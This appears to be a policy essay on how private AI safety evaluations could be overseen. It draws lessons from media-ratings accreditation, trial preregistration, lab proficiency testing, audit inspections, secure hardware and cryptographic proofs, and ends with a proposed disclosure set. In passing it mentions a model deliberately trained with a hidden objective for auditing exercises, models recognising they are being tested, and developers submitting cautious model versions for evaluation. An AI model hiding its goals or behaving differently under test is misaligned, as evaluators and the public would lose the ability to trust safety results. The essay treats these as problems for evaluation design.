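The Media Rating Council (MRC) tells the public only whether it has granted, denied, suspended or withdrawn accreditation, unless the company, the auditor and the MRC all agree to release more. Customers learn more, because the MRC's *Audit and Accreditation Process* requires companies to give them details such as response rates, adjustments to the data and errors in published reports.

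During the pandemic, Nielsen's panel of households deteriorated and the company undercounted viewers. In July 2021 the VAB, a trade group for television networks, asked the MRC to suspend Nielsen's accreditation, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen Puts National Ratings Accreditation On 'Hiatus'*. Nielsen requested a voluntary hiatus instead, but the MRC refused. On 1 September the MRC announced that it would suspend accreditation of Nielsen's national and local television services, according to Digital TV News' *MRC suspends accreditation of Nielsen local TV services* (2021). MediaPost's *MRC Re-Accredits Nielsen's National TV Ratings* reports that the MRC restored the national service's accreditation 19 months later, but not the local service's. Nielsen (2023) says independent auditors had reviewed its progress after an audit in November 2022.

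Nielsen went on selling ratings throughout the suspension. Its spokesman told AdExchanger (in *MRC Strips Nielsen Of Its National, Local TV Accreditation*) that the suspension would not affect the usability of its data. S&P Global (2021) thought the suspension created an opportunity for rival data, but when Nielsen regained its accreditation, no other national television service was accredited. The suspension probably pushed Nielsen to repair its panel, though the end of the pandemic must have helped too.

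A newer Nielsen service, which combines the panel with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions, has had a slower review. The MRC accredited it in January 2025. Over the next six months, its figures for viewers aged 25 to 54 averaged more than 10% lower than a year earlier, according to TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service*. In September the MRC told Nielsen to make four improvements to keep the accreditation. The MRC still hadn't reached a decision by March 2026. The head of the VAB complained in Marketing Brew's *Heading into upfronts, the accreditation of a major TV measurement product* (2026) that every problem had been visible by May 2025. Nielsen was still changing its modelling and weighting in August 2026, according to TV Technology's *Nielsen Details Improvements to Audience Measurement Capabilities* (2026).

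The MRC can be stricter with smaller products. In September 2026 it revoked the accreditation of Nielsen's portable radio meters in Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Jacksonville (Coats, *Nielsen PPM Accreditation Revoked in Four Major Markets*, 2026). It denied accreditation in 18 other markets and did not publish the decisions until 16 October (Spot and Web, *Radio USA, MRC revoca l’accreditamento Nielsen PPM in quattro mercati*, 2026). The same meters help Nielsen estimate how many people are watching a television together (MediaPost, *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets*, 2026), so any fault in them may also affect the national ratings.

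The MRC's audits are a good precedent for letting experts inspect a private AI evaluation method, but a poor one for warning the public quickly. They are also voluntary. In 2005 a U.S. Senate committee heard arguments for a bill that would have required Nielsen to accept the audits and any resulting changes, but Congress never passed it.

The people who vote on accreditation are not neutral either, since many may be clients of the company under audit, as MediaPost points out. But networks gain from high audience figures and advertisers from low ones, so neither side can easily skew the process in its favor. An AI version would need members with similarly opposed interests. Insurers and business customers lose money when a test misses a danger, and developers lose money when it raises a false alarm. Somebody would also have to represent the people outside the market who would suffer most from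 a catastrophe.

### Recording the plan and releasing old questions

Before it sees the model, an evaluator can write down its questions, its scoring rule and the result it would find alarming. To keep this plan private, it can publish only a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the plan's file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. An inspector who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan has not changed.

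Registering the scoring rule in advance costs almost nothing and stops an evaluator from choosing the rule after seeing which one pleases the customer. Medical research suggests that this matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US government before and after 2000, when registration became compulsory. They found that 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed in those years too, but the drop is hard to explain unless researchers also had less freedom to pick the best outcome.

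A hash can't show that the plan was good, or that the evaluator didn't record five plans and reveal one. A public register that numbers every plan would solve the second problem. Somebody also has to compare the plan with the final report. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, they found that 58 had discrepancies that warranted a correction letter.

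Publishing retired questions, where that is safe, lets outsiders look for faults the owner missed. In 1981, soon after New York passed a law requiring testing companies to disclose questions, a 17-year-old in Florida showed that a national school exam had the wrong official answer to a geometry question about two pyramids. The testing company raised about 240,000 scores.

The main weakness of releasing old questions as a check is that it comes late. A developer may have relied on a faulty question to release a model long before outsiders could see the question. Old questions may also differ from their replacements. An owner could release only its best old questions, so it should release all of them or a sample that someone else has drawn.

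### Repeating the test, and testing the evaluator

A second evaluator can run the same private test on the same model under a confidentiality agreement. If the two scores are close, the first evaluator probably didn't invent or miscalculate its result. Suppose a model gets about 40% of 300 questions right. Two honest runs would seldom differ by more than 8 percentage points by chance, and the usual gap should be smaller because both runs use the same questions.

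The two evaluators need exactly the same model, which is hard to arrange. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that companies hosting the same model can serve it with materially different capabilities. A model's answers also vary somewhat even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

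A rerun takes about as much computing as the original, so an overseer might repeat only a random fifth of evaluations, as in Gujarat. Reruns would not reveal mistakes in the test itself, because two careful evaluators using the same wrong answer key will agree.

Proficiency testing checks the evaluator rather than the method. In chemistry, an organiser sends many laboratories a sample whose contents it knows and compares their results. ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard, sets requirements for the organiser, including precautions against laboratories copying from one another. A common scoring method subtracts the accepted value from a laboratory's result and divides by a standard deviation the organiser has fixed. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a score above 3 or below −3 calls for action.

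For AI safety, the sample would be a model in which the organiser had planted a flaw. Researchers at Anthropic tried something like this in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access, did not. A scheme like this would therefore have to give every evaluator the same access, or the results would partly reflect differences in access.

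A small scheme can't distinguish well between good and mediocre evaluators. If each evaluator received five altered models and had to identify the flaws in at least four, one that normally misses three flaws in ten would still pass 53% of the time. Training the models is expensive, and a model can't be reused with evaluators who have learned its flaw.

Evaluators might also try harder when they know someone is testing them. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported that American drug-testing laboratories did much worse on samples disguised as routine work than on samples they knew to be tests. An organiser could disguise an altered model as an ordinary commission, but would need a developer willing to act as the customer.

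### How many questions an inspector should read

An overseer who wants to know whether the questions now in use are sound needs someone to read them, because none of the checks above can show this. The inspector could be the body that licenses evaluators or a team of specialists it hires.

Suppose the inspector picks *n* questions at random from a large set in which a share *p* are faulty. The chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of picking at least one faulty question is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% are faulty, an inspector who checks 30 questions has about a 79% chance of finding a faulty one, and needs to check 59 for a 95% chance.

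This assumes the inspector recognises every fault, which is optimistic. Early second reviewers of FrontierMath found errors in about 5% of the problems they checked, but Epoch eventually corrected or removed 42% of all the problems. If the early sample was typical, the reviewers noticed roughly one in eight of the faulty problems.

| Share of questions that are faulty | Faults the inspector recognises | Chance of finding one among 30 | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
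|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 79% | 59 |
| 5% | Half | 53% | 119 |
| 5% | One in eight | 17% | 478 |
| 1% | All | 26% | 299 |

Checking 59 questions would take 236 hours of work if two experts each spent two hours on every question. If the experts never miss a fault and find none in the sample, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the questions are faulty. Experts who miss some faults can conclude much less, so it would be sensible to include a few deliberately broken questions in the sample and see how many they catch.

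The inspector must also choose the sample. An owner that knew which 30 questions the inspector would read could fix those and leave the rest, so it should publish a hash of the full set before the inspector chooses.

Inspectors can examine more than the questions. The PCAOB, which oversees American audit firms, reads the working papers behind individual audits. In its 2023 inspections, it found that firms hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. The overall rate is probably lower because the board tends to pick risky audits, but most of these firms were experienced and knew they might be inspected. An overseer of AI evaluators should expect to find many problems too.

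### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

An evaluator could hide its questions from the developer, and the developer could hide its model from the evaluator, if they ran the test in a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a computer where the processor encrypts the data it works on, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the evaluator supplies an encrypted test. The sealed environment runs the test on the model and releases the score, along with a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the model, the test and the software. Outsiders can check the signature without seeing any of the three.

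Outsiders still have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, a group that included Georgia Tech researchers extracted signing keys from leading manufacturers' chips, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The attack requires physical access, so neither the developer nor the evaluator should host the machine.

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it, and they rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues used them in 2024 to prove models' scores on public test questions while keeping the models' weights secret. With private questions, the proof would refer to a hash of the question set, and outsiders would know only that the evaluator had used the set it committed to.

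Secure hardware is the more practical choice for now because these proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a test of 300 questions could take up to 75 hours, and the most capable models are far larger. Tests in which an AI agent works for hours with outside tools would be harder still.

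Either technique can prove that a stated test, run on a stated model, produced a stated score, but not that the test measures danger. The proof would be valid even if the test's answer key were wrong. The developer might also submit a specially cautious version of its model and sell another one, unless customers can confirm that they are using the version in the proof. A program also cannot prove that human judgements, such as METR's reviews of possible cheating, are sound.

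### Different reports for different readers

Readers of an evaluation don't all need the same details. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary or a redacted report, and give the full version to the developer's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. The MRC also has three levels of disclosure, but the public level reveals too little for AI safety, because a reader who learns only that a test is accredited can't tell what it failed to cover.

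Kalkar and colleagues suggest details the public version could include without exposing any questions. An evaluator would record the exact version of the system, its permitted and excluded uses, the safeguards it examined, and whatever it left out. The finding would apply only within those limits, so a new version would need a new review.

The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. The deadline gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, though clients may rely on a weak firm for a year without knowing it. A year is too long for AI, since a developer might release several models in that time. Thirty or sixty days would be more reasonable, with an exception for dangers that users need to know about immediately.

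Tiered reports make the public rely on people who have seen the fuller versions. The reports are worth having only if some of those people can act on a bad finding and don't work for the developer, so showing the fuller versions only to the developer's board would not be enough. Tiered reports also take more work, because somebody has to prepare each version and check that the summary matches the full report.

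Evaluators should be free at every level to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts when they can't obtain enough evidence, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept those accounts. AI rules need a similar consequence. Otherwise, a developer expecting a bad result could withhold records and proceed as though it had passed. The evaluator should also state why the evidence was insufficient, because a developer that refused access deserves different treatment from one whose model was too capable for any existing test.

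### What the July 2026 guidance asks evaluators to disclose

The International Network's guide lists far more for evaluators to record than to report. The Media Rating Council's *Minimum Standards For Media Rating Research* (2011) sets much firmer requirements for what users must receive.

| Subject | AI evaluators should record or keep | AI evaluators should report | Ratings companies must report |
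|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and method | What each test claims to measure and whether that is accurate | The objective | The population, area and survey method |
| Settings and changes | Settings they tried and discarded, the model's host, whether safeguards were on | How much reasoning effort the model used | Changes that may significantly affect results, with the estimated effect, in advance |
| Errors and uncertainty | Problems they found and how they dealt with them | Statistical uncertainty, and any signs that the model recognised the test | Standard errors, and known errors, omissions and biases that may be significant |
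| Sponsor | Nothing | Nothing | The client's name, if the survey was for a particular client |

The gap in the last row is surprising. Under the MRC's rule, Epoch would have had to name OpenAI when it first published FrontierMath results. The MRC also requires companies to keep their raw data for at least 11 months and records of errors in published figures for two years. The AI guide recommends that evaluators keep full logs, including those of any AI model that did the scoring, but doesn't specify for how long.

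The guide has useful advice for private tests. It recommends dividing the questions into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until the final run. An outsider who knew the size of the last group could judge how much evidence supports a score. In a 200-question test, that group might contain only 40 questions. The guide also defines preregistration strictly, as approving the experiments and even a draft report before work on the model begins.

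The network's guidance is for evaluators who run existing automated tests of capability. It leaves out how to build a test or interpret the results, as well as tests of safeguards, behaviour and AI agents, so it covers little of what a safety evaluation company with its own private tests would sell. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

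### A minimum disclosure set

An evaluator that keeps its test private could still publish the following with every result:

- **Interests:** who paid, who chose the evaluator, who owns the test, and who has seen the questions or answers.
- **Subject:** the exact model, whether its safeguards were on, the harness, the computing budget and the dates.
- **Purpose:** what the test is meant to measure, what it leaves out, and a few sample questions, or harmless imitations if real ones would be dangerous.
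- **Quality of the questions:** how many there are, how many people reviewed each, and the latest estimate of the error rate, with the size of the sample behind it.
- **Plan:** hashes of the questions, scoring rule and plan from before the test, any later changes, and the number of runs and model versions tested.
- **Result:** the score with its uncertainty, the score under other reasonable scoring rules, and any signs of cheating or of the model recognising the test.
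- **Outside checks:** who inspected the questions or repeated the test, what they found, and how the evaluator did in its last proficiency test.
- **Limits:** what the developer refused or redacted, the conclusion (which may be "insufficient evidence"), and the changes to the model that would make it out of date.

A competent evaluator already has most of this information, and almost none of it would help a developer train on the test or a competitor copy it. The outside checks are the most expensive part, and a small evaluator may not be able to afford them for every test. If it can't, it should say that nobody has done them.

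The most serious objection is that an evaluator could publish all of this truthfully about a test that measures the wrong thing. A biology test might have sound questions, a plan recorded in advance, a matching rerun and a signed statement from secure hardware, and still provide little evidence of whether a model could help someone grow a virus. The disclosures could do harm, because readers may trust a well-documented score more than an undocumented one. Nobody can check a test of catastrophic risk against the catastrophes it was supposed to predict, whereas Nielsen's customers can compare its ratings with other data on what people watched. Even with that data, some of them complained that corrections took far too long.

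Specialists need to read a test's private questions to judge whether they measure a danger, since disclosure can't fully answer that. At least one of those specialists should work for neither the evaluator nor the developer and be free to publish a dissenting opinion. Until such a specialist has examined the test, a regulator could reasonably investigate because of a bad result, but shouldn't let a developer release a model because of a good one.
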